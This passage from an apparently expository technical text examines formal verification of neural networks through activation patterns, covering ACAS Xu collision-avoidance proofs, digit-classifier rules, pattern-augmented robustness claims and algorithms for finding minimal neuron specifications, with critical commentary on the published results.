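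Linear programming can find such a box. Suppose the pattern fixes a neuron as off, which gives the inequality $W \cdot x + b \le 0$. Within a box, the left side is greatest at the corner where each input with a positive weight has its highest value and each input with a negative weight has its lowest. The inequality therefore holds throughout the box if

$$\sum_{W_i > 0} W_i\, hi_i + \sum_{W_i < 0} W_i\, lo_i + b \le 0.$$

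For a neuron that is on, $lo_i$ and $hi_i$ swap and the inequality reverses. Every condition is linear in the unknown bounds, so a standard solver can maximise the total width $\sum_i (hi_i - lo_i)$. Gopinath and colleagues also limit each range to the values that occur among the supporting inputs, and try to include as many of those inputs as possible.

Maximising the total width of the ranges can still leave one of them with only a single value, as the four-neuron network shows. For the pattern {N11 on, N12 off} with the supporting points (1, −1) and (2, −3), the bounds must satisfy $lo_1 > hi_2$ and $hi_1 + hi_2 \le 0$, and the greatest possible total width is 2. The square $1 \le x_1 \le 2$, $-3 \le x_2 \le -2$ reaches this maximum, but so does the line segment $x_1 = 1$, $-3 \le x_2 \le -1$, which has no area.

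For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues list 20 boxes from their proved patterns, all for "clear of conflict". At the printed precision, 18 of them fix at least one input variable to a single number, most often $\psi = -3.14$. The data must be partly responsible, because a box has no range in a variable if all the supporting inputs share the same value for it. The total width of a box also depends on the units, and a few hundred feet of range would outweigh any possible change in an angle unless the variables are rescaled first.

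Experts on the system confirmed several properties that the method turned up, including this one:

$$31{,}900 \le \text{range} \le 37{,}976, \quad 1.684 \le \theta \le 2.5133, \quad \psi = -2.83,$$

$$414.3 \le v_{own} \le 506.86, \quad v_{int} = 300 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{clear of conflict}.$$

The intruder is about 10 to 12 kilometres away, beside the drone or behind it, and is flying in nearly the opposite direction. The two aircraft have effectively passed each other, so a turn would serve no purpose. An engineer can check this statement without knowing anything about neurons, which is an advantage over the layer pattern. But the statement covers only encounters in which the intruder flies at exactly 300 feet per second on exactly that relative heading.

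The experts can judge whether an advisory makes sense, but not whether the network gives it everywhere in the box, which is what the verifier checks. Gopinath and colleagues computed boxes both for patterns they had proved and for high-support patterns that Reluplex could not prove within 12 hours, and they do not say which kind of pattern each confirmed example came from.

### Dropping inputs that do not matter

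Some input variables may be irrelevant to a pattern in a particular situation. To find them, Gopinath and colleagues start from one concrete input, which gives every variable a value. They then try dropping each value in turn, and leave that variable free if a verifier can show that the pattern still holds. The values that remain form a *minimal assignment*. This takes at most five checks with five variables, but could take 784 for an image with 784 pixels. As with neurons, the result can depend on the order in which they try the values.

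They applied this to a layer-2 pattern for "clear of conflict" with a support of 51,704. Starting from one of the supporting inputs, they could free both speeds, which left

$$\text{range} = 48{,}608, \quad \theta = -3.14, \quad \psi = -2.83.$$

The intruder is then nearly 15 kilometres directly behind the drone and flying almost the opposite way. It makes sense that the speeds do not matter, since the aircraft move apart at any speed. The experts called this a valid and new property of the network. It applies to a very narrow set of situations because three of the five inputs must have exact values. The advisory follows only if the layer-2 pattern is a true rule.

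### Splitting a proof at a hidden layer

An engineer often already has a requirement of the form $A \Rightarrow B$, where $A$ is a region of inputs and $B$ is the advisory that the network should give there. An inferred layer pattern $\sigma$ can serve as a stepping stone:

$$\frac{A \Rightarrow \sigma \qquad\quad \sigma \Rightarrow B}{A \Rightarrow B}$$

Logicians call such an intermediate statement an *interpolant*. The proof of $A \Rightarrow \sigma$ involves only the part of the network up to the pattern's layer. The proof of $\sigma \Rightarrow B$ does not depend on $A$, so it can be reused for every other region with the same required advisory.

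To prove that the four-neuron network outputs class 1 whenever $1 \le x_1 \le 2$ and $-3 \le x_2 \le -1$, it is enough to show that N21 is on throughout this box, because {N21 on} implies class 1.

A coarse pattern $\sigma$ has few conditions, so $A \Rightarrow \sigma$ is easier to prove, but the pattern may be too weak to imply $B$. A finer pattern makes $\sigma \Rightarrow B$ easier to prove and $A \Rightarrow \sigma$ harder.

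Gopinath and colleagues tested the rule on three requirements, all with the advisory "clear of conflict". For each, they extracted patterns at every layer and chose the pattern that covered the most data points in the region. For all three requirements, this was the large pattern at layer 5.

| Requirement | Region $A$ | Direct proof | Proof using the layer-5 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000–60,760 feet; intruder at least 40° off the drone's heading, on one side, flying almost exactly the opposite way; both aircraft fast | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
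| 2 | 12,000–62,000 feet; the same on either side; almost any speeds | no result after 12 hours | parallel jobs of 1 hour, then of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | beyond about 55,948 feet; any angles; fast drone, very slow intruder | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

For requirement 1, the rule worked as intended and cut the time by more than three quarters. However, the pattern had to fix 48 of the 50 neurons in layer 5 before it implied the advisory, and the other half of the proof had to show that none of these 48 neurons switch anywhere in the region. This was possible because layer 5 has at most four combinations of neuron states across the region. A region where more neurons switch would not fit such a narrow pattern.

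Requirements 2 and 3 have much larger regions, and the pattern covered only part of each. Gopinath and colleagues took data points that satisfied the pattern and used the states of earlier layers to form closed patterns around them. They had to prove the advisory itself for these parts, because the layer-5 pattern implied the advisory only after strengthening. For the rest of each region, they computed an under-approximation box for each closed pattern, divided the area outside the boxes into pieces, and ran the verifier on the pieces in parallel.

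The times for these two requirements are hard to compare with those of the direct proofs, because the longest job determines how long a person waits but not how much computing the whole proof takes. Eight simultaneous jobs of an hour and a half on the server's eight cores would use 12 core-hours, more than double the 5 hours of the direct proof on one core. A fair test would also have split the original region without using any pattern and run the direct proof on the pieces in parallel. If the boxes were as thin as most of the 20 in the published list, they removed no volume from the region, and the speed-up in the second stage came from the splitting alone. The proof of requirement 2 is still a gain, since the direct attempt had produced nothing.

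Faster verifiers have since weakened the case for this technique on networks of this size. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that tools typically took 1 to 30 seconds per ACAS Xu instance. Those instances are not the same as the three requirements, so the times don't measure the improvement exactly.

### Correct advisories and safe flights

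Each of these results concerns one advisory at one moment. In flight, the drone turns, the geometry of the encounter changes, and the system computes a new advisory from the new measurements. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* therefore argues that a safety guarantee must account for the aircraft's motion.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a specific failure. A drone and an intruder aircraft are at the same altitude, and the drone has already cleared the intruder's path. The intruder starts about 61,000 feet behind the drone and flies almost ten times as fast. The networks first give "clear of conflict" several times, then advise a weak right turn. The turn eventually takes the drone back into the intruder's path, leading to a near mid-air collision that would not have happened without the advice.

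A proof that the network gives "clear of conflict" inside one box does not exclude this, because the drone may leave the box a second later, and the previous advisory helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next. To rule out such a sequence, someone would have to prove properties of all the networks involved and combine them with a model of how the aircraft move.

### Rules for handwritten digits

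The digit experiments tested whether the same methods work when there are hundreds of inputs and none of them means much alone. For the proofs, Gopinath and colleagues used a very small classifier, with ten hidden layers of ten neurons each, that came with Reluplex. They report 22 input properties from iterative relaxation and 8 layer properties from decision trees.

The support of the 22 input properties ranges from 1 to 3,904 of the 60,000 training images, and ten of them cover a dozen images or fewer. The property with the most support, for the digit 6, fixes 11 neurons, whereas one for the digit 9 fixes all 100 and covers a single image. None of the 22 is for the digit 7.

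A layer property for the digit 6, which fixes only the ten neurons of the first layer, also covers 3,904 images. It is probably the same rule without its one condition on layer 2. If this shorter rule is true, the longer one is not minimal.

Most of the layer properties cover far more images with far fewer conditions. Six of the eight fix six to ten neurons in one layer and have supports of 3,075 to 5,333 images. MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images per digit, so each of these six properties covers about half to nine tenths of the images of its digit.

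The other two supports, 19,962 for the digit 0 and 18,735 for the digit 1, are not believable as printed. A true rule for 0 can cover only images that the network labels 0, so the network would have to label a third of all images 0 and almost another third 1, which no working classifier would do. Unlike the other six rules, these two fix neurons in two layers, so perhaps their support was counted differently. Without a recount, these figures are not evidence that a single pattern can cover so many images.

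Some of the candidate rules failed. Each counterexample is an image that satisfies the same pattern as some correctly classified training images and is close to them in pixel space, but the network labels it differently. Gopinath and colleagues treat these images as signs of possible vulnerabilities. Trying to prove a rule can therefore reveal adversarial inputs even when nobody has specified a radius around an image.

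Under-approximation boxes are harder to read for digit images than for the drone, because each box has 784 separate brightness ranges. Gopinath and colleagues therefore show each box as a set of pictures, one with every pixel at its lowest permitted value, one with every pixel at its highest, and others with values in between. If the underlying pattern is a proved rule, the network is guaranteed to give all of these new images the same label. Boxes from an input property look like variations on one handwritten digit. For layer properties, they drew boxes around five randomly chosen supporting images, and these showed the same digit in different handwriting styles.

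This is a stronger explanation than the usual heatmap, which highlights the pixels that mattered for one prediction and provides no guarantee about other images. But a few pictures are a small sample of a 784-dimensional box, and a viewer still has to guess what the images have in common.

### A 1 misread as a 2

Gopinath and colleagues used the same technique to describe a mistake, in which the network labelled an image of a 1 as a 2. They extracted the image's activation pattern and computed a box inside the pattern's region. The network labels every image in the box as a 2, so a developer can draw as many more examples of the error as they like.

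This is useful because misclassified images are rare and scattered, and it is hard to find the cause of an error from one example. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that developers study the new images and retrain the network on them, though they do not report trying this. Someone would first have to check that the images still look like a 1, because the pattern guarantees only the network's output. An image near the edge of the box might be a smudge with no correct label, or might even look like a 2.

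### Replacing the later layers with rules

The last experiment used rules to make a digit classifier faster. The program runs the network up to some layer and checks whether the neuron states match a rule for one of the digits. If they do, it returns that digit at once. Otherwise, it runs the rest of the network. Gopinath and colleagues call this *distillation*, a term that usually means training a small network to imitate a large one.

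The shortcut would never change an answer if the rules were proved. For this experiment they used likely properties instead, because proofs would have taken too much computation. The classifier had eight hidden layers, including four convolutional ones, and an accuracy of 0.9943. They learned rules on the 4,608 neurons of the first pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small group of neurons. They kept the rules whose accuracy on 5,000 validation images exceeded a chosen threshold, then measured speed and accuracy on separate test images.

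At a threshold of 0.98, the shortcut reduced the average running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 0.9943 to 0.9903. The drop in accuracy is small in absolute terms, but it raises the number of errors per 10,000 images from 57 to 97, a 70% increase. Whether the time saved justifies the extra errors depends on how serious an error is. A lower threshold admits more rules, which saves more time but causes more errors.

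The threshold is also less strict than it looks for rules that few validation images satisfy, because a small sample can easily miss a rule's exceptions. More validation data or a minimum support for each rule would help.

Gopinath and colleagues repeated the experiment at the second pooling layer, which is closer to the output. The rules saved less time and reduced accuracy less there, because they replaced less of the network.

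They also point out that the modified classifier satisfies its rules by construction. If a pattern holds, the program returns the corresponding digit, so "this pattern implies 5" is true of the new system and needs no proof. This includes images on which the original network would have given a different answer, and the rule may well be wrong about what those images show.

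## One activation pattern for a whole class of images

Several of the digit rules from 2019 covered more than half of the training images of one digit, but they came from a network with only 100 hidden neurons. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues looked for a single pattern per digit in networks with four or six layers of 256 neurons each. They then used a verifier to check whether the network assigns the right digit to every input that satisfies the pattern.

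### Why balls around training images miss the test images

The largest radius for digit images in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. That is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. Geng and colleagues measured the distance between all pairs of MNIST images of the same digit, and for every digit even the closest pair is much further apart than 0.05. A ball of that radius around one MNIST image therefore contains no other MNIST image of the same digit.

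Larger balls soon include misclassified images. In the earlier example, where the test image is a 1, a provable ball around the closest training image must have a radius below 0.2, but the test image is 0.53 away.

These distances are large partly because they measure only the largest difference in any single pixel. Moving a thin pen stroke sideways by one pixel can put two nearly identical digits almost 1 apart. The argument therefore counts only against balls that use this distance, and a neighbourhood that allowed small shifts might reach further. The argument also matters only if the proof has to exist before a new image arrives, because a verifier can always try to prove a ball around that image afterwards.

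### Mining a pattern from the images of one digit

The mining rule is simple. Run the network on all training images of one digit and let $p_k$ be the share of them for which neuron $k$ is on. Then choose a threshold $\delta$ above ½ and build the pattern as follows:

$$k \text{ is fixed as on if } p_k \ge \delta, \qquad \text{as off if } p_k \le 1 - \delta, \qquad \text{and left free otherwise.}$$

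A lower $\delta$ fixes more neurons and gives a finer pattern. (Geng and colleagues call this "relaxing" the pattern, although it becomes harder to satisfy.)

The pattern can fix neurons in every layer, and it is usually not closed, so its region need not be convex. The rule uses only images of the digit itself, so it does not select for patterns that exclude other digits. The rule also fixes every neuron that passes the threshold, whether or not a proof needs it. Geng and colleagues later remarked in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that such patterns contain many redundant neurons.

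*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* illustrates the rule with a six-neuron network that separates ten green points from ten red ones. The red points produce three combinations of states.

| N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 | N6 | Red points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | off | off | on | off | 7 |
| off | on | off | off | on | off | 2 |
| on | on | off | off | on | on | 1 |

At $\delta = 1$ the pattern for red is {N2 on, N3 off, N4 off, N5 on}, because these four neurons are in the same state for every red point. (The paper prints N4 as on and N5 as off. This must be a mistake, since no red point satisfies the printed pattern and two green ones do.) At $\delta = 0.9$ the rule adds "N6 off", which holds for nine red points, and at $\delta = 0.8$ it also adds "N1 on", which holds for eight.

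### What the threshold measures

The paper's formal definition requires at least a share $\delta$ of the images to satisfy the whole pattern, while the mining rule applies $\delta$ to each neuron separately. The two agree at $\delta = 1$, but below that, different images can fail at different neurons, leaving less than a share $\delta$ that satisfy the whole pattern. In the example with $\delta = 0.8$, two red points fail "N1 on" and a third fails "N6 off", so only seven of the ten satisfy the pattern, and the definition requires eight.

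If the pattern fixes $m$ neurons, the mining rule guarantees only that at least a fraction $1 - m(1-\delta)$ of the training images satisfies it. At $\delta = 0.99$, the rule guarantees nothing for patterns that fix 100 or more neurons.

The gap is large in practice. At $\delta = 0.99$, only 84% of the test images of a 1 satisfy the pattern for 1. The use of test images instead of training images cannot explain this, because at $\delta = 1$, where every training image of a 1 satisfies the pattern by construction, 99% of the test images do too. If the exceptions were independent across neurons, 17 neurons that each match the pattern on 99% of the images would be enough to lower the share to 84%.

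Geng and colleagues describe their algorithm as approximate, yet their conference slides present $\delta$ as the share of images that satisfy the whole pattern. Treating $\delta$ as a setting and measuring the coverage separately is safer. The table shows the totals of their counts for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| $\delta$ | Test images of a 1 that satisfy the pattern for 1 | Test images that satisfy the pattern of their own digit | Matches with the pattern of another digit |
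|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 9,749 (97%) | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 7,815 (78%) | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 2,924 (29%) | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 778 (8%) | 0 |

Going from 1.00 to 0.99 removes almost nine tenths of the wrong matches and a fifth of the right ones. Going further to 0.95 removes nearly all the remaining wrong matches, but then most images no longer satisfy any pattern.

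### The proof for the digit 1

A verifier needs few changes to work with a pattern. Each fixed neuron becomes a linear equation and an inequality, so the verifier no longer has to consider both of the neuron's states. When a pattern fixes more neurons, its property therefore tends to be easier to prove, and is also more likely to be true.

Geng and colleagues started from a training image of a 1 and used Marabou to check, for each of the nine other digits, whether the network gives that label anywhere in a region. Each experiment had a 10-minute limit.

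| Region | Digits ruled out | Digits with a counterexample | Digits without a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | none | 0, 2, 8 | 6 |
| Same ball, pattern at $\delta = 1.00$ | 3, 6 | 0, 2, 8, 9 | 3 |
| Same ball, pattern at $\delta = 0.99$ | all nine | none | none |
| All images, pattern at $\delta = 0.99$ | all nine | none | none |

The last row is the main result of the paper. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1 includes every possible image. If $\sigma_1$ is the pattern for 1 at $\delta = 0.99$, the proved property is

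$$\forall x \in [0,1]^{784}:\quad x \text{ satisfies } \sigma_1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network labels } x \text{ as } 1.$$

No image of any kind can satisfy the pattern and receive another label, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 lie in this one region. Balls around training images covered none. Geng and colleagues believe that nobody had formally verified a significant share of unseen test images before. (The 2019 coverage figures were for training images.)

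The result does not automatically extend to the other digits. Geng and colleagues report a proof over the whole input space only for the 1, which also has the highest coverage of the ten digits at $\delta = 0.99$. The 8 has the lowest, at 71%. Images of a 1 are also much more alike than images of other digits by a second measure of distance, which combines the differences in all pixels.

The corresponding rule for the digit 9 is false in the four-layer network. In a separate experiment, Marabou found an image that satisfies the pattern for 9 at $\delta = 0.99$ but that the network labels as a 4. The published proofs for 0 and 7 cover balls of radius 0.3 around particular images.

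The proof also covers only the label that the network gives. An image of a 7 can satisfy the pattern for 1 and receive the label 1. Geng and colleagues show several test images that satisfy the pattern for the predicted digit but have a different human label, and they argue that the human labels are wrong. That is plausible for some untidy handwriting, but they chose the examples because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how often human labels are wrong. One of the images has the human label 7 and, according to the caption, satisfies the verified pattern for 1. Their coverage counts include no such image at $\delta = 0.99$, so the caption and the counts may refer to different networks or settings.

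"Property inference for deep neural networks" suggests that the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but the proof supports only a much weaker claim.

### Whether one image can satisfy two patterns

For any two digits $i \ne j$, no input should satisfy both $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$. Geng and colleagues call this *non-ambiguity*. It is obvious when one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off. In the six-neuron example, N4 and N5 separate green from red in this way. Otherwise, a verifier has to search for an input that satisfies both patterns.

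At $\delta = 1.00$, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that satisfies both patterns for every pair of digits. The network can give such an input only one label, so at least one pattern in each pair does not imply its digit. So at most one of the ten patterns can be a true rule, even though almost every test image satisfies the pattern of its own digit. At $\delta = 0.99$, they proved that no input satisfies both patterns in any of the 45 pairs.

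This property is weaker than the one they proved for the digit 1. Two patterns that imply different digits cannot overlap, but patterns that do not overlap may still contain misclassified images. The pattern for 9 passed the test even though it includes an image that the network labels as a 4.

### Adding a pattern to a ball

For networks and digits where a proof over the whole input space is out of reach, Geng and colleagues combine the pattern with a ball. They keep only the images in the ball that also satisfy the pattern:

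$$B^+(x, \epsilon, \sigma) = \{\,x' \in B(x,\epsilon) : x' \text{ satisfies } \sigma\,\}.$$

They tested this on seven MNIST instances from the 2021 competition that were known not to be robust, because each had a known adversarial example in the ball. With the pattern at $\delta = 1.00$ and a radius of 0.05, Marabou ruled out every wrong label for one of the seven. At $\delta = 0.99$ it did so for all seven, and for six of them even at a radius of 0.3.

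They repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons. This network has no pattern at $\delta = 1.00$, presumably because no neuron has the same state for every training image of a class. They again took seven images with known adversarial examples, but checked only one wrong label per image, the next class in the list. The table gives the number of images for which Marabou ruled out that label.

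| Radius | $\delta = 0.99$ | $\delta = 0.95$ | $\delta = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 of 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Geng and colleagues describe the three successes at 0.12 as a verifiable bound ten times larger than before. They add that the corresponding input space is $10^{3072}$ times bigger, since each of the 3,072 input numbers has ten times the range. That ratio compares two complete balls, but the proof covers only the part of the larger ball that satisfies the pattern, and nobody measured the size of that part.

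### The adversarial examples are still there

Geng and colleagues conclude that inputs that were not robust "can be augmented with a NAP [neural activation pattern] to be robust." This wording is misleading because the network is unchanged and still mislabels the adversarial example, which is still in the ball. The new statement is true because its precondition excludes the example, but an attacker can still use that image.

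Any input can become "robust" in this sense. In the four-neuron network worked by hand, N21 is on exactly where class 1 wins. At the input (2, 0.85), $y_1$ is only 0.005, and raising $x_2$ by 0.05 makes class 1 stop winning. But with {N21 on} as an extra condition, the input is "robust" at every radius, because the condition excludes every point where class 1 does not win.

The value of such a proof therefore depends on how much of the ball it still covers. It covers the cases that matter in ordinary use if most harmless changes to an image, such as slight noise, leave its pattern intact, but it covers almost nothing if the slightest change breaks the pattern. Geng and colleagues did not test how often harmless changes break the pattern.

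The definition requires the network to label the original image correctly, but it does not require that image to satisfy the pattern. At $\delta = 0.90$, only 8% of the MNIST test images satisfy the pattern of their digit, and there are no coverage figures for CIFAR-10. The region in one of the three successes at radius 0.12 could therefore exclude the photograph at its centre. It could also contain no images, which would make the proven claim trivially true.

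Geng and colleagues justify filtering the ball on the grounds that large balls contain what they call garbage images, which no longer look like anything, and that a wrong label on such an image is not a failure of the network. They accept that the resulting robustness is limited to a given activation pattern. Their argument supports using some filter at a radius of 0.3 or 1, though nothing shows that the pattern keeps the recognisable images and removes the garbage. The argument is less convincing at 0.05, where the altered images are usually still easy to read.

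### Using the pattern as a certificate

A better defence of the method is that a program can check the precondition, so the user does not have to assume that inputs satisfy the pattern. The network already computes the neuron states for every prediction, and comparing them with the pattern takes almost no extra computation. Geng and colleagues propose that a verified pattern could serve as a certificate for individual predictions. If a new image satisfies $\sigma_1$, it lies in the region the proof covers, which contains no adversarial image with another label.

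However, the pattern spans the layers of the network, so the program has to run most or all of the network to check for it. By then it can read the label, so the user learns nothing new from the proof that the network labels this image as a 1.

A user would rather know whether the label is correct, and the evidence for that is statistical. No image satisfies two patterns at $\delta = 0.99$, so the counts imply that 7,839 of the 10,000 test images satisfy one of the ten patterns. In 24 of these (0.3%), the human label differs from the pattern's digit. The rate is low, but it was measured on ordinary test images, and Geng and colleagues do not give the network's error rate on the other 2,161 for comparison.

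Suppose an attacker alters an image of a 1 until the network labels it as an 8. The proof guarantees that the altered image no longer satisfies $\sigma_1$. But a program that checks certificates would check the image against $\sigma_8$, because the prediction is 8, and would raise an alarm only if the image fails to satisfy that pattern. Neither the proof for 1 nor non-ambiguity rules out an altered image that satisfies $\sigma_8$. An experiment would be needed to measure how often this happens.

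### Beyond ReLU networks

The method assumes that inputs of one class produce similar states inside the network. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives some independent support for this. The positions of very large activations were the same for images within a class but differed between classes. The proposed explanation is that the network moves each class into its own region, where few neurons switch, and the boundaries where neurons switch accumulate between classes. In a digit classifier, suppressing the largest activations moved inputs back to where these boundaries are dense. These findings concern the size of activations in particular images, so they make class-wide patterns more plausible but don't prove that any exist.

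Many newer networks, including most language models, use smooth functions in place of the ReLU, and a neuron then has no clear off state. Geng and colleagues had already suggested dividing a neuron's values into more than two ranges. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, instead learn a separate threshold $t$ for each neuron. For a given class, they choose the $t$ that maximises the *purity*:

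$$\text{share of the class with output} \ge t \;+\; \text{share of all other inputs with output} < t.$$

A purity of 2 means that the neuron separates the class perfectly, and a neuron that carries no information scores 1. The method keeps the purest neurons for each class, records which combinations of them exceed their thresholds, and uses a decision tree to reduce these combinations to a shorter set of rules.

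They applied this to DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter language model that sorts Twitter posts into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules on the first layer classified only 39% of the test posts correctly. Rules on the last of the six layers classified 80.58% correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself.

Even with equal accuracy, the rules and the model could make their mistakes on different posts. In four smaller tasks, Geng and colleagues measured directly how often the two agreed and found 90% to 93%. Each emotion needed 20 to 38 alternative patterns at the last layer, instead of one. Geng and colleagues write their rules with "for all $x$", but they fitted them to data and used no verifier, so the rules are only likely properties.

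Proving them would be much harder than in the ReLU case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out that, for exact verification with smooth functions such as tanh, whether a general procedure can decide the resulting constraints depends on contested hypotheses. The usual workaround is to allow a fixed tolerance in the answer, which makes the problem NP-complete again, even for networks only six neurons wide.

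Another option is to change the network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces the smooth activation function in a small language model with a piecewise linear one, LeakyReLU, so that a solver can check statements about the model exactly. The solver verified explanations of how the model chooses closing quotation marks and brackets. The model has about 8,000 parameters, roughly one eight-thousandth as many as DistilBERT, and each of its two tasks has only 128 possible inputs.

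## Finding the fewest neurons that still guarantee the output

A pattern mined from all the images of a digit fixes hundreds of neurons, including many that a proof doesn't need. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues remove as many neurons from the pattern as they can while still being able to prove the output. A pattern with fewer conditions covers more inputs, and the neurons that remain might show what the prediction depends on.

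The problem comes from the analysis of ordinary programs. A program analyser can track each part in more or less detail, and more detail takes more time. Liang, Tripp and Naik (2011), in *Learning Minimal Abstractions*, asked how little detail is enough to prove a given fact, for example that two threads never interfere with each other's data. Two of the three algorithms below are adapted from theirs.

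### Why fixing more neurons can only help

Adding a condition to a pattern can only shrink its region, so a proof for one pattern also holds for every finer pattern. Geng and colleagues call verification *monotone* for this reason. The proof does not carry over to coarser patterns, though, so each time a condition is removed, the verifier must run again.

Finding the true pattern with the fewest neurons is much harder than finding a minimal one. Geng and colleagues describe an exhaustive method that tries every pattern with one neuron, then every pattern with two, and so on. With $n$ neurons, this can take $2^n - 1$ calls. They therefore settle for a minimal pattern, which may fix more neurons than the smallest one does. In the four-neuron network worked by hand, the result could be {N11 on, N12 off} instead of {N21 on}.

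The same idea applies to input features. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a set of features a minimal sufficient explanation if fixing them guarantees the prediction while the others vary within a small ball, and freeing any one of them breaks the guarantee.

### Coarsen: one neuron at a time

The first algorithm, Coarsen, starts from the mined pattern of a class and uses the verifier to check whether the pattern implies the class. If it doesn't, Coarsen returns nothing. Otherwise, it goes through the neurons once, removing each one's condition and restoring it if the proof fails. The 2019 greedy relaxation did the same around a single input, but it had to start with the last layers to keep its patterns closed, while Coarsen can use any order.

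Because of monotonicity, one pass is enough to reach a minimal pattern, and it takes about one call per neuron in the starting pattern.

This guarantee assumes that the verifier always gives an answer. Geng and colleagues used Marabou with a limit of five minutes per call and kept a neuron if its call timed out. The final pattern is still valid, but some of its neurons may be there only because Marabou was too slow. They don't report how often calls timed out.

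### StochCoarsen: many neurons at once

If only a few neurons matter, testing them one by one wastes most of the verifier calls. StochCoarsen instead keeps each neuron with probability $\theta$ and frees the rest in one step. If the verifier proves that the smaller pattern still guarantees the output, the algorithm continues from that pattern; otherwise, it draws another random selection.

Suppose the starting pattern contains a minimal pattern of $s$ neurons. A selection is certain to work if it keeps all $s$, which has probability $\theta^s$. Lowering $\theta$ frees more neurons per success but makes success less likely. With $s = 20$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a selection keeps all 20 about once in a million attempts.

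The best compromise follows from a short calculation. Each success multiplies the number of unnecessary neurons by about $\theta$, so it takes roughly $\ln n / \ln(1/\theta)$ successes to remove them, and each success takes $\theta^{-s}$ attempts on average. The product of the two,

$$\frac{\theta^{-s} \ln n}{\ln(1/\theta)},$$

is smallest at $\theta = e^{-1/s}$, where it equals $e \cdot s \cdot \ln n$.

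For $s = 20$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the algorithm should keep each neuron with probability 0.95. All 20 needed neurons then survive with probability of about $1/e$, or 0.37. Removing the others takes about 140 successes, which is the $s \log n$ that Geng and colleagues state as the order of growth. Since each call succeeds with probability of about $1/e$, this requires about 375 calls. Their proof adds $s + 1$ calls for a final stage once few neurons remain, so the full bound is about 400 calls, compared with 1,000 for Coarsen.

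Nobody knows $s$ in advance, but the optimal success rate is $1/e$ whatever $s$ is. Geng and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting $\theta$ during the search, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure, so that about 37% of the attempts succeed.

The saving depends on *sparsity*, meaning that only a small fraction of the parts matter. In the programs Liang and colleagues studied, proving the absence of races required extra detail for only 0.4% to 2.3% of the components. For 1,000 neurons, the bound for StochCoarsen is better than one call per neuron only if $s$ is at most about 50.

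### OptAdvPrune: learning from adversarial examples

The third algorithm, OptAdvPrune, does not use the verifier until the end. It runs two standard attacks, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, on training images of a class to find similar images that the network mislabels. It then collects every neuron whose state for any mislabelled image differs from the starting pattern. The new pattern fixes only these neurons.

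A true pattern must exclude every mislabelled image. If such an image disagrees with the starting pattern on exactly one neuron, every true pattern made from the same conditions must keep the condition on that neuron. If it disagrees on several, a true pattern must keep at least one of those conditions, but the image doesn't determine which, so OptAdvPrune keeps them all.

Geng and colleagues look for *essential* neurons, which they define as all those that appear in at least one minimal pattern. Despite the name, a proof can leave out an essential neuron. In the four-neuron network, N11, N12 and N21 are all essential, but none of them is needed for every proof. {N21 on} guarantees the output without the first layer, and {N11 on, N12 off} guarantees it without N21.

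They also describe the collected neurons as an upper bound on the essential ones. In principle, a finite set of adversarial examples could provide such a bound. Neuron states have only finitely many combinations, so one mislabelled input for each combination in which mislabelling can occur would be enough. If the starting pattern does guarantee the output, each of these inputs disagrees with it on at least one neuron, so fixing the collected neurons to their states in the pattern would exclude them all. The collected neurons would also include every neuron that appears in a minimal pattern coarser than the starting one.

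However, an attack does not show when the set is complete. Suppose the starting pattern in the four-neuron network is {N11 on, N12 off} and the attack finds only (4, 3), where class 2 wins. Both first-layer neurons are on at (4, 3), so it differs from the pattern only on N12, and the algorithm returns "N12 off". This rule fails at (−1, 0), where the scores tie. Adding (−1, 0) to the examples restores the condition on N11, and the rule holds again.

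Until a verifier confirms the result, adversarial examples can show that certain conditions are necessary, but not that the collected conditions are sufficient. The attacks also search only near training images, while a rule for the whole input space must exclude mislabelled inputs far from any training image. Once a verifier has proved that the collected pattern guarantees the output, the pattern's size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest pattern that does so.

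If a proof fails, Geng and colleagues generate more adversarial examples and try again. This usually makes the pattern larger, because each new example can add neurons but never removes any. With enough examples, the algorithm may return the starting pattern.

### Results on tumours and digits

Geng and colleagues tested the algorithms on two networks. One classifies tumours from measurements in the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset and has four layers of 32 neurons. The other classifies digits and has four layers of 256 neurons. The starting patterns used a threshold of 0.95 for the tumour network and 0.99 for the digit network. Each cell gives the number of fixed neurons, with the number of verifier calls in brackets.

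| Class | Starting pattern | Coarsen | StochCoarsen | OptAdvPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, label 0 | 102 | 31 (102) | 42 (47) | 61 (1) |
| Tumour, label 1 | 93 | 32 (93) | 45 (41) | 54 (3) |
| Digit 0 | 751 | 480 (751) | 532 (33) | 618 (15) |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 491 (745) | 559 (27) | 630 (18) |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 506 (712) | 562 (25) | 699 (21) |

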